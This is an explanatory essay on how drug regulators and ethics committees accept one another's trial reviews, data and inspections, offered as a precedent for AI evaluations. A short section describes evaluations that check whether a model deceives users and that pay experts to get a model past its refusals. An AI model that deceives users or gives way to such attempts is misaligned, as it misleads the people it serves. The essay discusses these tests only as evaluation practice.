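# Mutual recognition of ethics review in multinational clinical trials as a precedent for AI evaluation

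## Ethics review, trial data and AI evaluations: the basic terms

Mutual recognition is an arrangement in which each side accepts the other's decisions, data or inspections in place of its own. In medical research, it is one way to avoid repeated reviews of the same study. A clinical trial, which tests a treatment on people, often needs patients from several hospitals or countries, and each of these may review the study before anyone can join. Drug regulators and ethics committees have spent decades trying to accept more of one another's work. Governments that test advanced AI models now face a similar problem because a company can release a model in dozens of countries on the same day, and few governments have the staff or access to test it themselves.

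An ethics committee is a body independent of the researchers that must approve a study on people before it starts. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB). The sponsor is the company or institution that starts a trial and takes responsibility for it, and the protocol is the document that sets out how the trial will run. Good clinical practice (GCP) is the international standard for designing, running, recording and reporting trials. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry write technical rules together, publishes it as guideline E6.

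### One trial in three countries

TB-PRACTECAL was a tuberculosis trial sponsored by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) at seven sites in Belarus, South Africa and Uzbekistan. Patients whose tuberculosis resisted the standard drug rifampicin received either one of several new 24-week drug combinations or their country's usual treatment, which took 36 to 96 weeks. The paper *TB-PRACTECAL* (Berry, du Cros and colleagues, 2022) lists the approvals that the trial needed. On the sponsor's side, the ethics committees of MSF and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which was to analyse the data, reviewed the trial. Ethics committees and drug regulators for the sites also reviewed it.

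Hospitals in the same country could have different ethics committees. For a sub-study of how patients' bodies handled the drugs, one South African committee approved the work at two hospitals and another approved it at two others, according to *Pharmacokinetics, bactericidal activity and toxicity of short oral regimens for rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis*. With a committee in Minsk and the two on the sponsor's side, there were five committees for two countries.

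The ethics committee protects trial participants. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), it reads the protocol, the consent forms, the recruitment advertisements, any plan to pay participants and the evidence that the doctors in charge are qualified. It should have at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one with no tie to the hospital.

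The drug regulator, the government body that oversees medicines, decides whether the sponsor may give an experimental treatment to people. If the sponsor later applies to sell the drug, the regulator also judges the results. *Oversight of research*, a one-page guide from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), contrasts the regulator's direct dealings with the sponsor with ethics oversight, which the state carries out indirectly by accrediting committees that deal with the researchers.

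The hospital has to agree that it can carry out the trial and sign a contract. These steps attract less attention than ethics review and can take longer. *Regulatory delays in a multinational clinical stroke trial* (de Jonge, Reinink and colleagues, 2021) reports how long each step took for a trial with more than 80 sites in nine European countries, which began in 2015 under rules that the European Union has since replaced. The median ethics review took 87 days and the median review by a regulator 91. Five of the nine countries also required the hospital's own approval, which took a median of 61 days. The slowest steps were legal contracts, which took 201 days with each country's coordinating institution and 194 with each hospital. A single ethics decision for all nine countries would not have shortened these contract steps. For the sites in the original plan, the median time from first submission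 to opening was 784 days, even though some of the steps overlapped.

### Why the same protocol goes through many reviews

Much of the repetition is a legal requirement, based on the belief that a local committee knows things a distant one will miss. Dove and Garattini (2018), in *Expert perspectives on ethics review of international data-intensive research*, describe the assumption that local experts are best placed to judge the risks, the consent procedure, the recruitment plan and the participants' rights under local law. Such knowledge is usually called local context, meaning facts about a site or country, such as its law, language, standard of care and population.

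Local context changed the TB-PRACTECAL trial. Patients could join from the age of 15 in South Africa but only from 18 in Belarus and Uzbekistan. In Belarus and Uzbekistan, a patient who became pregnant and wanted to continue the pregnancy had to leave the trial. In South Africa, she and her doctors could decide with the trial's medical monitor whether she would stay on the new drugs. The comparison treatment also varied, because each country used the regimen it had approved.

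It is harder to say how often a repeated review catches something important. One study of neglected tropical diseases took more than half a year, from May 2012 to January 2013, to go through six committees in five countries. *The Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research on Neglected Tropical Diseases* reports that the national committees asked for minor changes that applied only to their own countries, and that the researchers never had to resubmit the common protocol.

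Rahimzadeh, Ambe and de Vries (2023) describe the wider dispute in *Enhancing Reciprocity, Equity and Quality of Ethics Review for Multisite Research*. Raffaella Ravinetto, as chair of MSF's ethics board, and colleagues defended "double ethical review", in which committees in the sponsor's country and the host country each examine the study. They argued that universal principles still need translating into rules and practices, which vary from place to place. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues saw too little evidence that local knowledge adds much, or that a local committee is the best way to obtain it. The professionals who dominate most committees also may not know their neighbours' concerns especially well.

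Repeated reviews also get faster with practice. In two successive trials of another tuberculosis drug, with no recognition agreement in place, approval in four countries took 8, 20, 41 and 32 weeks the first time and 1, 9, 26 and 1 weeks the second. *Building clinical trial capacity to develop a new treatment for multidrug-resistant tuberculosis* attributes the faster approvals to familiarity with the process and to the approval already in place for the first trial.

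### Harmonisation, reliance, joint review, equivalence and mutual recognition

People often use these five words loosely, and official names can be misleading. The stroke trial in nine countries used a European scheme called the Voluntary Harmonisation Procedure, which was actually a joint review. Several national regulators assessed the application together, and each then decided for itself. Those decisions were due within 10 days of the joint assessment, but the median was 105 days. The examples below are imaginary variations on TB-PRACTECAL.

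| Term | Meaning | What it would look like in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation | Jurisdictions make their rules alike, with no duty to accept one another's decisions | All three countries demand the same consent form, and each still runs its own review |
| Reliance | One authority gives weight to another's assessment but keeps responsibility for its own decision; it can run one way | Uzbekistan's regulator studies the South African assessment of the drugs and then makes up its own mind |
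| Joint review | Several authorities or committees assess the same application together, after which each decides for itself | Reviewers from all three countries discuss the protocol in one meeting, then go home and issue three decisions |
| Equivalence | A finding that another system, though different, protects people at least as well | South Africa concludes that Belarusian committees, under their own rules, protect patients as well as South African ones do |
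| Mutual recognition | Each side accepts the other's decision, data or inspection in place of its own | An approval in Minsk counts in Johannesburg, and an approval in Johannesburg counts in Minsk |

In both reliance and mutual recognition, a reviewing body does the assessment and a relying body uses it, either in place of its own work or to inform its own decision. Under mutual recognition, every party takes both roles at different times.

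The ethics working group of the COVID-19 Clinical Research Coalition, a network formed in April 2020 to promote research for people in poorer countries, gives a detailed definition of mutual recognition for ethics committees. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe it as a cooperative system in which one competent committee recognises another's decision on a study that involves more than one institution. A "committee of record" carries out one full review for all the sites, applying shared standards and taking advice from the local committees. Each local committee then reads the decision and either accepts the terms, which lets its site take part, or rejects them, in which case the site recruits nobody.

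The group borrowed the idea from the legal theory of equivalence, under which two regimes are equivalent when a shared regulatory process produces the same outcome in both. Governments already use that theory in securities regulation and in rules on sending personal data abroad. The group's two preconditions for ethics review were that the committees have equivalent procedures and agree to recognise one another. It deliberately did not require them to agree on substance, because it thought that making every committee interpret ethical principles in the same way would disregard the moral traditions of different societies.

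Legal equivalence concerns outcomes, but the working group compares procedures, and two committees can follow identical procedures and still disagree. The local right of refusal allows for such disagreement, but it means that a sponsor cannot count on a recognised approval to hold at every site. Because committees may still refuse, the Coalition's model falls somewhere between reliance and mutual recognition in the strict sense. Dove and Garattini propose a tighter version, in which committees accept the outcome of each other's reviews so that no further full local review is necessary. They wrote it for research on genetic and health data and expressly excluded clinical trials. Rahimzadeh and colleagues consider their own system premature, partly because committees in poorer countries doubt that it would treat them fairly.

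### A standard, data, an inspection or a decision

Arguments about trust between regulators often go wrong because the parties are talking about accepting different things. An authority that accepts a standard agrees on how the work should be done, but makes no commitment about any particular trial. An authority that accepts data uses results gathered elsewhere, as when a regulator in a country where TB-PRACTECAL did not run reads the trial's results before licensing the drugs. The E6 guideline's stated objective is to make it easier for regulators to accept one another's trial data. It does not oblige any ethics committee to accept another committee's approval.

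Under GCP, an inspection is a regulator's official review of a trial's documents, facilities and records. A regulator that accepts a foreign inspection relies on the foreign inspector's report instead of sending its own inspectors. The clearest example is from drug manufacturing. *A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition* (Sachdeva, 2024) recounts that in 2009 the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations signed a binding agreement to accept one another's factory inspection reports. The agreement covered only finished medicines, excluding vaccines and other biological products. Members had to agree on a standard first. They had three years to bring their inspectorates up to a common international framework, and the agreement applied only to reports from inspectorates that met it.

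Accepting a decision means treating another authority's yes or no as one's own. This is the most demanding form of recognition, and for ethics decisions the difficulty goes beyond whether the other authority is competent. A data check, by contrast, is mostly factual. An inspector can compare the sponsor's database with the laboratory's original records, and if a patient's sputum test was positive in one and negative in the other, an inspector from any country will see the mismatch. Some judgement remains, such as whether patients in Minsk are similar enough to patients in Manila for a result from one city to apply in the other, but more evidence can usually reduce that uncertainty.

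An ethics decision rests on facts too, such as a drug's known side effects, but it also requires a judgement about whether the risk is worth taking and who may agree to take it. Safety data can help a committee decide whether a 16-year-old with drug-resistant tuberculosis should be able to join a trial with a guardian's consent, but they cannot settle the question. Committees therefore reach different decisions. Between 2005 and 2007, researchers submitted a genetic study of critically ill patients for approval in 18 European countries. Nine approved it within a month. Hungary first rejected it and took more than two years to approve it, too late to recruit any centres there. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that 14 countries had lay members on their committees, while in Hungary and three others every member was a doctor. It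 is unclear whether this contributed to the rejection, but a relying body would want to know a committee's makeup.

### What a frontier model evaluation is

A frontier model evaluation tests what a highly capable AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. To test ability, testers might give the model a set of computer networks to break into and count the successes. To test behaviour, they might look for signs that the model deceives its users. To test safeguards, they might pay experts to try to get the model to answer questions it should refuse. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and other effort that testers use to bring out the model's best performance. A model that fails with one short prompt may succeed with better tools and fifty attempts, so a low score can result from either limited ability or inadequate elicitation.

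Developers run most of these evaluations on their own models before release. Independent organisations such as METR, an American non-profit, run others, as do AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. Several of these institutes no longer have "safety" in their names. In 2025, Britain's became the AI Security Institute and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have worked largely by agreement with developers, and several national institutes have also tested models together.

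A second government could accept any of the four objects. A standard would cover, for example, how much elicitation effort a test needs and what the testers must record. The data would be the scores and the transcripts of what the model did. An inspection would find that the testers had proper access to the model and ran the tests as they reported. A decision would be that a model is safe enough to release, or that its developer must first strengthen the safeguards. For now, governments will mostly be asked to accept data, because in most countries the developer decides on release and there is no official decision to recognise. Accepting the data takes more judgement than accepting a laboratory record, since the relying government has to decide whether the elicitation was good enough.

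Going from data to a decision would raise the same question of values as an ethics review, which is how much risk to tolerate for how much benefit. A local ethics committee can keep its own patients out of a trial by rejecting it, and the Coalition's version of mutual recognition depends on that power. The decision is harder for AI in one respect, because a government that rejects a foreign judgement on a model can keep the model off its own market, but somebody abroad can still use it to attack the country's hospitals.

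## Good clinical practice: one standard for trials in many countries

A regulator that accepts trial data from abroad needs some assurance about how the trial doctors worked. Since 1996, the main source of that assurance has been E6, the ICH guideline on good clinical practice. E6 has helped regulators use one another's data on a very large scale, but it has left ethics decisions to the committees that local law puts in charge of them.

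### How ICH makes a guideline

The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) began in April 1990, when drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States met at the Brussels offices of EFPIA, the European industry federation. According to *Pharmaceutical Technology*, they met mainly to plan a conference. It took place in November 1991. In 2015, ICH became a Council and a non-profit association under Swiss law. Its founders wanted to spare companies from repeating trials for each market. Thomas Cueni of the international industry federation IFPMA recalls in ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) that before 1990 every country had its own requirements, some of which conflicted.

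An ICH guideline goes through five steps. At Step 1, experts from the regulators and industry jointly write and sign off a technical document. At Step 2, all members, including the industry associations, must reach consensus on it, and the regulators then adopt it as a draft for public comment. At Step 3, each regulator runs a consultation at home, and the experts then go through the replies. At Step 4, the regulators adopt the final text, and the industry members have no vote. At Step 5, each regulator puts the guideline into effect in its own country or region. ICH's steering committee released a draft of E6 in April 1995 and approved the final version on 1 May 1996.

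ICH relies on regulators to implement its guidelines (Step 5). They commit to doing so when they join, and must show beforehand that they have already implemented ICH guidelines. Each regulator moves at its own speed. ICH adopted the main text of the current version on 6 January 2025, and it took effect in the European Union on 23 July, according to *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, a page kept by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). For some months after each revision, two regulators can therefore be applying different versions of the standard.

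### What E6 requires

ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026) divides the work between the ethics committee, the sponsor and the investigator, who is the doctor in charge of the trial at a site. It covers the committee's membership, the documents it reads and how it reaches a decision. The committee needs written procedures and must decide at announced meetings with a quorum. Only members who took part in the discussion and are independent of the investigator and the sponsor should vote. The committee should give the reasons for its decision in writing and explain how to appeal. Nobody may join the trial until the committee has documented its approval, and it has to keep reviewing the trial afterwards, more often if the risks are higher.

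Investigators must follow the approved protocol, departing from it only to remove an immediate hazard to a participant, and must record every deviation. They or their staff explain the trial to each person and obtain a signed consent form. They report serious adverse events, such as a hospital admission or a death, to the sponsor immediately.

The sponsor designs the trial, chooses the investigators, monitors their work and reports safety problems. It may pay a contractor to do much of this but remains responsible for that work, including the integrity of the data.

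The duty to keep records is probably the most useful one for a foreign regulator. Sponsors and investigators must keep a trial's essential records securely and show them on request to regulators, the sponsor's monitors and auditors and, where appropriate, ethics committees. Hospitals must let inspectors in. An inspector from another continent can then trace a number in the company's application back to a patient's chart. A government that wanted to rely on another's AI evaluation would need access to similar records, such as the transcripts and tool settings behind each score.

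### The revisions of 2016, 2025 and 2026

In 2016 ICH kept the original text and inserted additions. According to Twomey (2025), in *Overview of ICH E6 R3 renovation*, these were meant to encourage more efficient ways of running trials and to update the rules on electronic records. Peter Twomey, head of inspections at the EMA, chaired the group that wrote the next version for the regulators.

That version, E6(R3), was a rewrite. It opens with 11 principles, and a first annex explains how to apply them to most trials. The sponsor now has to identify in advance the factors on which participants' safety and the reliability of the results depend, and concentrate its checks there. In a tuberculosis trial, the sputum results would be one such factor. A new section on data governance gives investigators and sponsors shared duties for data from capture to destruction. Eglovitch (2025) reported in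 *ICH adopts E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practices* that the final text went further than the 2023 draft on computer systems, with new passages on security, validation and system failures.

On 3 June 2026 ICH adopted a second annex for less traditional trials. These include trials that take place within ordinary medical care, follow patients at home instead of at a hospital, or use existing data such as health records. The annex will take effect in the EU on 15 January 2027. The guideline's cover date is 16 June 2026, when ICH merged the annex with the rest of the text and corrected some errors.

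### Foreign data and local ethics decisions

EU law requires the trials behind an application to sell a medicine to comply with GCP, wherever they took place. EMA's *International workshop Meeting Report* (2011) covers 347 applications that the agency received between 2005 and 2009. The pivotal trials, the main trials on which an application rests, used more than 44,000 sites in 89 countries. Only 38.8% of their patients were treated in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. North America accounted for 35.2%, Central and South America for 9.2%, the Middle East, Asia and the Pacific together for 7.8%, and Africa for 3.0%.

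These figures describe what companies submitted and include no comparison from before 1996, so they cannot show how much of this cross-border trial activity E6 caused. Drug companies were also expanding abroad for other reasons. Still, a European regulator could hardly have judged trials from 89 countries if each country had kept its own rules for what a trial record should contain.

Even so, E6 does not require a regulator to accept any particular result. A regulator can find that a foreign trial was properly run and still doubt that the results apply to patients in its own country. This is one of the issues in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) dispute over trials run only in China.

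E6 does even less to make one country's ethics decisions count in another. It requires independent review by an ethics committee but does not specify how many committees should review a trial, or in which country. A country could accept its neighbour's approval or demand a separate one from every hospital, and comply either way. Having five committees review the TB-PRACTECAL sub-study in two countries was compatible with the standard. Local rules also determine whether a 16-year-old must give formal assent, and whether the sponsor or the investigator applies to the committee.

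A shared standard has not made ethics committees equal in quality. In September 2010, 14 years after ICH approved E6, the EMA held a workshop for about 140 people from some 43 countries. They agreed that ethical principles are universal, though the procedures for applying them may depend on culture. They also recognised that the quality of ethics committees varied widely, both between and within countries, and wanted national accreditation or audits to check it. E6 has no inspectorate of its own, so a body would need such checks before it relied on another committee's decision.

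### How regulators check compliance, and share the checking

The sponsor checks the sites first, by monitoring them during the trial. Regulators usually inspect later, when a company applies to sell the drug. The FDA completed 2,836 routine GCP inspections for such applications between 2017 and 2023, or about 400 a year (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025, *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*). That is a small sample. The EMA's figures for 2005 to 2009 imply more than 100 trial sites per application.

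Since no agency can visit most sites, the FDA and the EMA began sharing GCP inspection plans and findings in September 2009. In an 18-month pilot they exchanged more than 250 documents about 54 products, then made the arrangement permanent. In December 2013 they extended the sharing, including of negative findings, to studies of generic drugs (PharmTech, *FDA and European Medicines Agency Announce Generic-Drug Application Inspections Initiative*, 2013). Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) joined through a second pilot from June 2017 to December 2018.

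EMA, FDA and PMDA's *EMA-FDA and PMDA GCP Pilot Collaboration Report* analyses 20 applications that all three agencies received. They carried out 209 inspections for these drugs, 94 by the FDA, 82 by the PMDA and 33 by the EMA. Among the 155 inspections at investigators' sites, there were only two cases in which two agencies separately inspected the same site for the same application. The agencies took this as a sign that they were avoiding duplicate work, but the evidence is weak. The report has no figure for overlap before the agencies began sharing inspection information, and agencies that each visit a handful of sites out of a hundred or more will often choose different sites by chance. The evidence for wider coverage is more convincing, because each agency had inspection results for more sites than it could have visited alone.

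Timing limited the benefit of sharing, which helps most when the agencies are reviewing a drug together. Only 5 of the 24 applications that went to all three arrived within 60 days of one another. The commitment was also loose, since an agency that learned of a recent foreign inspection "may consider" using the results instead of sending its own team. Each agency keeps the choice, so this is reliance. According to Citeline's *Practice Makes Good*, a joint FDA–EMA report concluded that the two agencies needed more time working together before they could rely on each other's GCP findings.

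One way to judge whether they should is to check whether their inspectors find the same faults. *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* (Sellers, Mihaescu and colleagues, 2022) compared 49 inspections, in support of 31 applications, that both agencies had carried out between 2009 and 2015. The table gives the results as reported in *FDA and EMA mostly align on GCP inspection deficiencies, study finds* (Eglovitch, 2022). Each cell shows the number of places where both agencies found that type of fault, out of the number compared.

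| Type of fault | Investigators' sites | Sponsors and contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the protocol | 22 of 25 (88%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Poor documentation | 17 of 25 (68%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Trial management | not compared | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| Protection of participants | 11 of 19 (58%) | not compared |
| Handling of the study drug | 10 of 23 (43%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |

Sellers and colleagues, most of whom worked at the FDA, considered the findings comparable and thought they supported the existing exchange of reports. That seems fair for departures from the protocol, where an inspector can compare the protocol with what happened. Agreement was lower on the protection of participants, the part of an inspection closest to an ethics committee's work, although 19 sites are too few to draw firm conclusions from the difference. Eglovitch describes the inspections as joint. Inspectors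 who work side by side can discuss what they find, so two teams visiting separately might agree less.

The agencies also recorded different numbers of findings at investigators' sites, 320 for the EMA and 170 for the FDA. An agency relying on its partner's inspections would have to know whether a short list of findings meant that a site had few problems or that the partner had a higher threshold for reporting them.

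### The GVK Biosciences affair

In 2014 regulators had to decide what to do about a site in Hyderabad, India, that one inspectorate no longer trusted. GVK Biosciences, a contract research organisation (a company that runs studies for drug makers), tested generic medicines there. Most such tests are bioequivalence studies, in which volunteers take the generic and the original drug at different times and laboratories check whether both produce similar levels in the blood. If they do, the maker of the generic does not have to repeat the large trials done on the original.

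Inspectors from the French medicines agency, ANSM, visited Hyderabad on 19–23 May 2014 and concluded that staff had falsified electrocardiograms, the recordings used to check volunteers' hearts. *Data Integrity*, a news report on the case, states that at least ten people were involved between July 2008 and 2013. BioCentury's *EMA recommends suspending drugs tested by Indian CRO* (2015) reports nine affected trials.

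The European Commission asked the EMA to review every medicine whose approval in an EU country had relied on the site, and the review began on 25 September 2014. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg suspended 25 generics on their own authority without waiting for the result, according to GaBI Online's *EMA recommends suspending generics from GVK Bio* (2015). The EMA's scientific committee issued its recommendation in January 2015 and, after some of the companies asked it to look again, confirmed it on 21 May with one medicine removed from the list. The Commission made the recommendation binding on 16 July. It took effect on 21 August in all 28 member states, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*.

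The committee had looked at more than 1,000 "pharmaceutical forms and strengths", counting a 5 mg and a 10 mg tablet of the same drug as two. EMA's *GVK Biosciences* (2015) reports that about 700 were recommended for suspension and about 300 were allowed to stay because their makers had enough data from other sources. The EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. National authorities could keep a drug available if patients had no adequate alternative, and the company then had 12 months to supply new data.

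The falsified heart tracings were a safety check on the volunteers, while equivalence depends on the blood measurements. But the committee saw no good reason to trust the site's other records, because the falsification had gone on for at least five years and involved many staff. Competent regulators can disagree about how much doubt to tolerate.

FDAnews' *FDA Inspection Gave Beleaguered GVK Bio Plant Clean Bill of Health* (2014) reported in December that the FDA had recently inspected the same site and found no evidence of safety or efficacy problems with the generics bound for the United States. The EMA had no evidence of harm either, so the two positions are closer than they look. The agencies still acted differently, and the American drugs stayed on the market, even though both agencies used the same standard and had agreed the year before to share negative findings from this kind of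 study.

Indian objectors also disputed the facts. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *'Unjustified' ban of GVK-tested drugs has damaged India, says Pharmexcil* (2015), the country's export council for medicines complained that ANSM had given no scientific evidence of manipulation. It added that two British inspectors auditing the company at the same time had not mentioned the matter in their report, and that 37 audits and inspections by leading regulators had found no systemic fault. GVK's chief executive told Reuters that an expert panel set up by the Indian government had also found no manipulation, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *India May Take WTO Action After EMA Drug Suspension* (2015).

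The British inspectors' silence is weak evidence by itself, since two teams can sample different files in the same building. The 37 clean visits mean either that the French were wrong or that visits of this kind can miss a long-running fraud. The EMA's committee reviewed the case twice and kept its conclusion, which makes the second explanation more likely. If that is right, a relying authority should not treat a good inspection record as proof of good data.

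India then postponed trade agreement talks over the dispute. Indian and EU chief negotiators had been due to meet on 28 August, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *Indian government suspends EU trade talks over spat with GVK Biosciences* (2015) reported. The EU replied, in Business Standard, that it had to protect patients and the credibility of its approval system.

Inside the EU, a French inspection led to action in 28 countries because EU law provided for a joint review that ended in a binding decision. The EU had no similar arrangement with the United States or India. Although those countries shared a standard with the EU, their governments could each weigh the French findings for themselves.

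### Who wrote the standard, and for whom

India could not vote on E6. The 1996 text came from three rich regions, and the companies it would govern helped write it. *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, an academic study of how drug policies converge, reports that the international industry federation funded and housed ICH in its early years. It also reports that industry and regulators had equal votes on standards in that period, and that company representatives could chair the drafting groups.

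In 2012 ICH gave regulators the final say on adopting guidelines, and in 2015 it opened membership to regulators from more countries. By June 2021 it had 18 members, including the regulators of Brazil, China, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and Turkey, and 33 observers, among them India and South Africa.

ICH's drafting has changed less than its voting. In May 2021, 441 of the 759 experts in its working groups, or 58%, came from the founding and standing members, a category that covers the regulators of the EU, Japan, the United States, Canada and Switzerland and the three founding industry associations. Industry also still takes part in the consensus at Step 2, before the public sees a draft. The practical argument for this is that companies run many of the trials and know which rules are workable. The same argument will come up for AI evaluations, where the developers know the most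 about their own models. The drawback is that people who run small trials, or take part in them, join the process later.

Academic researchers made that complaint most sharply. They often run trials on small budgets to compare medicines that doctors already prescribe, and they thought the paperwork for an experimental drug was out of proportion for such trials. Some sent an open letter to ICH and the EMA. Twomey lists their concerns, including a "one-size-fits-all" approach and the use of GCP for studies to which it did not apply.

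E6(R3) addresses much of this criticism. One of its two new principles is that procedures should be proportionate to the risks to participants and the importance of the data, without unnecessary burden. For patients, only risks beyond those of their usual medical care count, so a trial of two familiar drugs should need lighter checks than a trial of a new one. The guideline formally applies only to trials of medicines that sponsors intend to submit to regulators, and researchers may depart from its detailed annexes if they can justify it. In Twomey's summary, data must be good enough to support a decision but need not be perfect.

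Proportionality makes the standard easier to follow but harder for a foreign regulator to verify from a distance. With a fixed checklist, the regulator knows what "complies with GCP" involved. Two trials that comply with E6(R3) may have had very different amounts of monitoring, so the regulator has to decide whether each sponsor judged its own risks sensibly. Sponsors will probably stay cautious until they see how inspectors treat a lighter approach. To prepare, the EMA trained GCP inspectors in October 2024 and again in May 2025, two months before the new text took effect in the EU.

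## Foreign trial data at the US Food and Drug Administration

American law sets its own conditions for foreign trial data in the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 312.120), and the FDA decides for itself whether a trial has met them. Before testing an unapproved drug on people in the United States, a sponsor must file an investigational new drug application (IND), so that the FDA can examine the plan and stop it if necessary. A sponsor that runs a trial abroad may file an IND but does not have to. Section 312.120 covers foreign trials without an IND, which the FDA may know nothing about until the results arrive.

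The FDA adopted its present rule in 2008. That year, the journalist Jill Wechsler reported that about half of the pivotal submissions the agency received included some foreign data, and that it had approved a few drugs on foreign studies alone. Many of the foreign trials had investigational new drug applications (INDs). The rule applied to only a minority of studies, according to FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception*.

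### The conditions in section 312.120

The FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) contains the agency's rule on accepting foreign trials and its replies to 32 public comments. The FDA accepts a foreign trial as support for an investigational new drug application (IND) or an application to sell a drug if the sponsor designed and ran the trial well and followed good clinical practice, and if the agency can validate the data by inspecting the site when it thinks this is necessary.

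The rule has its own short definition of GCP, and any trial that complies with E6 meets it. The FDA chose not to write E6 itself into the rule, partly because it wanted to accept trials from countries with other comparable standards and partly because other bodies can change E6. Some commenters proposed that a European trial's registration number, or a statement that a trial had followed Japan's version of GCP, should be enough to show compliance. The FDA rejected these proposals and also declined to accept proof that the host country's law required GCP. It judges each trial on its own documents, regardless of the host country's reputation.

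As under E6, an independent ethics committee must approve the trial in advance and keep reviewing it, and participants must freely consent. Consent is not required in some life-threatening emergencies if the committee has found in advance that it is not feasible. The committee must be "adequately constituted", which the FDA takes to mean that it has a reasonable number of members with the right qualifications and experience. Beyond that, the FDA leaves the committee's membership and procedures to the host country. It does not ask whether the host government approved the committee, and it rejected a suggestion that sponsors be required to prove the members' training in bioethics or the committee's accreditation. No American board has to review the trial again. The FDA therefore relies on a foreign ethics committee every time it uses such a trial, but only for the results, and no patient in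 the United States joined a trial on the basis of that committee's decision.

The sponsor must send the FDA 11 kinds of supporting information. These include the investigators' qualifications, a description of the hospitals, a detailed summary of the protocol and results, the name of the ethics committee and a summary of its decision, and accounts of how staff obtained consent, what participants received for taking part and how the sponsor monitored the trial. The FDA knows less about foreign hospitals than American ones, and it uses the hospital descriptions partly to decide where to send inspectors.

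FDA inspectors who visit a foreign trial site may need to see original hospital records. If foreign law forbids the sponsor to disclose them, the sponsor and the FDA must agree on another way to validate the data, or the agency will not rely on the data. The FDA may also consider foreign inspectors' findings, but it keeps the right to inspect the site itself. A sponsor can ask the FDA to waive any of these requirements.

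If a trial does not meet the conditions, the FDA will not accept it as support for an application, but it will still examine the data, because even a badly run trial may reveal a danger. Sponsors therefore have to submit those trials too. The distinction between accepting and examining data became important in 2026, when a House committee proposed that the FDA not consider some foreign data at all.

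### From the Declaration of Helsinki to good clinical practice

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, publishes the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles for research on people. Until 2008, a foreign trial without an IND had to follow the Declaration's 1989 version or the host country's law, whichever protected participants more. *Foreign clinical studies not conducted under an IND* (2001), in the Code of Federal Regulations, set the general requirement that such trials be conducted "in accordance with ethical principles acceptable to the world community".

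In 2004, the FDA proposed replacing the Declaration of Helsinki with good clinical practice (GCP) in its rules on foreign trials. It argued that GCP specifies who is responsible for tasks such as monitoring the trial and reporting harm, and gives more assurance about the quality of the data. The Declaration condemns badly run trials but gives no guidance on how to run one well. The FDA also objected that the World Medical Association could revise the Declaration at any time, possibly in ways that conflicted with American law.

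The FDA was concerned about a conflict with two provisions of the 2000 version of the Declaration of Helsinki. Paragraph 29 required researchers to test a new treatment against the best existing one, and allowed a placebo or no treatment only where no proven treatment existed. Paragraph 30 would have assured participants of access, after the trial, to the best treatment identified in it. The FDA replied that American law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations", a different standard for trial design, and that access to treatment after a trial was a question of health policy outside its mission.

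*FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* (2008) reported that health advocates said the new rule weakened ethical protections. Several commenters noted that the World Medical Association, which wrote the Declaration of Helsinki, represented doctors in 82 countries, whereas E6 came from regulators and companies in three regions. The FDA answered that 27 countries took part in ICH and that anyone could comment on its drafts. Other commenters feared for participants in poor countries, or pointed out that E6 did not cover conflicts of interest or the duty to publish results. Several asked the FDA to require both documents, since sponsors had complied with both before.

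The FDA's case is convincing on data quality, and other American laws did cover conflicts of interest and the publication of results. Its reply to the request for both documents is weaker, because it mostly repeated that GCP already protects participants. A committee could satisfy GCP and still approve a placebo trial that the 2000 Declaration would have ruled out. The change also removed the clause that gave participants whichever protection was greater, although a host country could still enforce its own law.

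The FDA seems to have been concerned mainly that an outside body could alter American requirements. It applied the same reasoning to E6, which it had helped to write. In 2009 the FDA presented the rule as a success for harmonisation. According to Clinical Pathways' *OGPS and FDA discuss FDA’s Role in the DoH Revision* (2025), the World Medical Association brought FDA staff in early on the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki to give a regulator's view.

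### Sintilimab and the American patient

A foreign trial can meet the conditions in section 312.120 and still produce results that do not apply to American patients, who may respond differently or receive other treatments. A separate rule, section 314.106, covers approval based solely on foreign data and requires that the data apply to the American population and American medical practice.

Sintilimab is a cancer drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent asked the FDA to approve it as a first treatment for some patients with lung cancer, based on a trial in 48 hospitals, all in China. In February 2022 the agency's Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, voted 14 to 1 that the companies should first run further trials to show that the results applied to American patients and medical care, according to AgencyIQ's *External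 groups seek to chart course for global oncology trials*.

The FDA turned the application down in March. It recommended a trial in several countries to compare sintilimab plus chemotherapy with the standard treatment, using a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new treatment is no worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The FDA wanted to know how the drug performed in a wider population and against the treatment that American patients would otherwise receive. Inspections could not have shown this, even if the records at all 48 hospitals were perfect.

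Two senior FDA cancer officials, Richard Pazdur and Harpreet Singh, had discussed the application in *The Lancet Oncology* that February. They wrote that the FDA's flexibility about data from a single country should depend on how innovative the drug was. They also raised the reliability of the data, citing a 2016 study that concluded that 80% of China's clinical trial data were fraudulent. Such a figure is weak evidence about any one trial. The FDA can inspect a hospital's records if it doubts them, but it needs further evidence to determine whether the results apply elsewhere.

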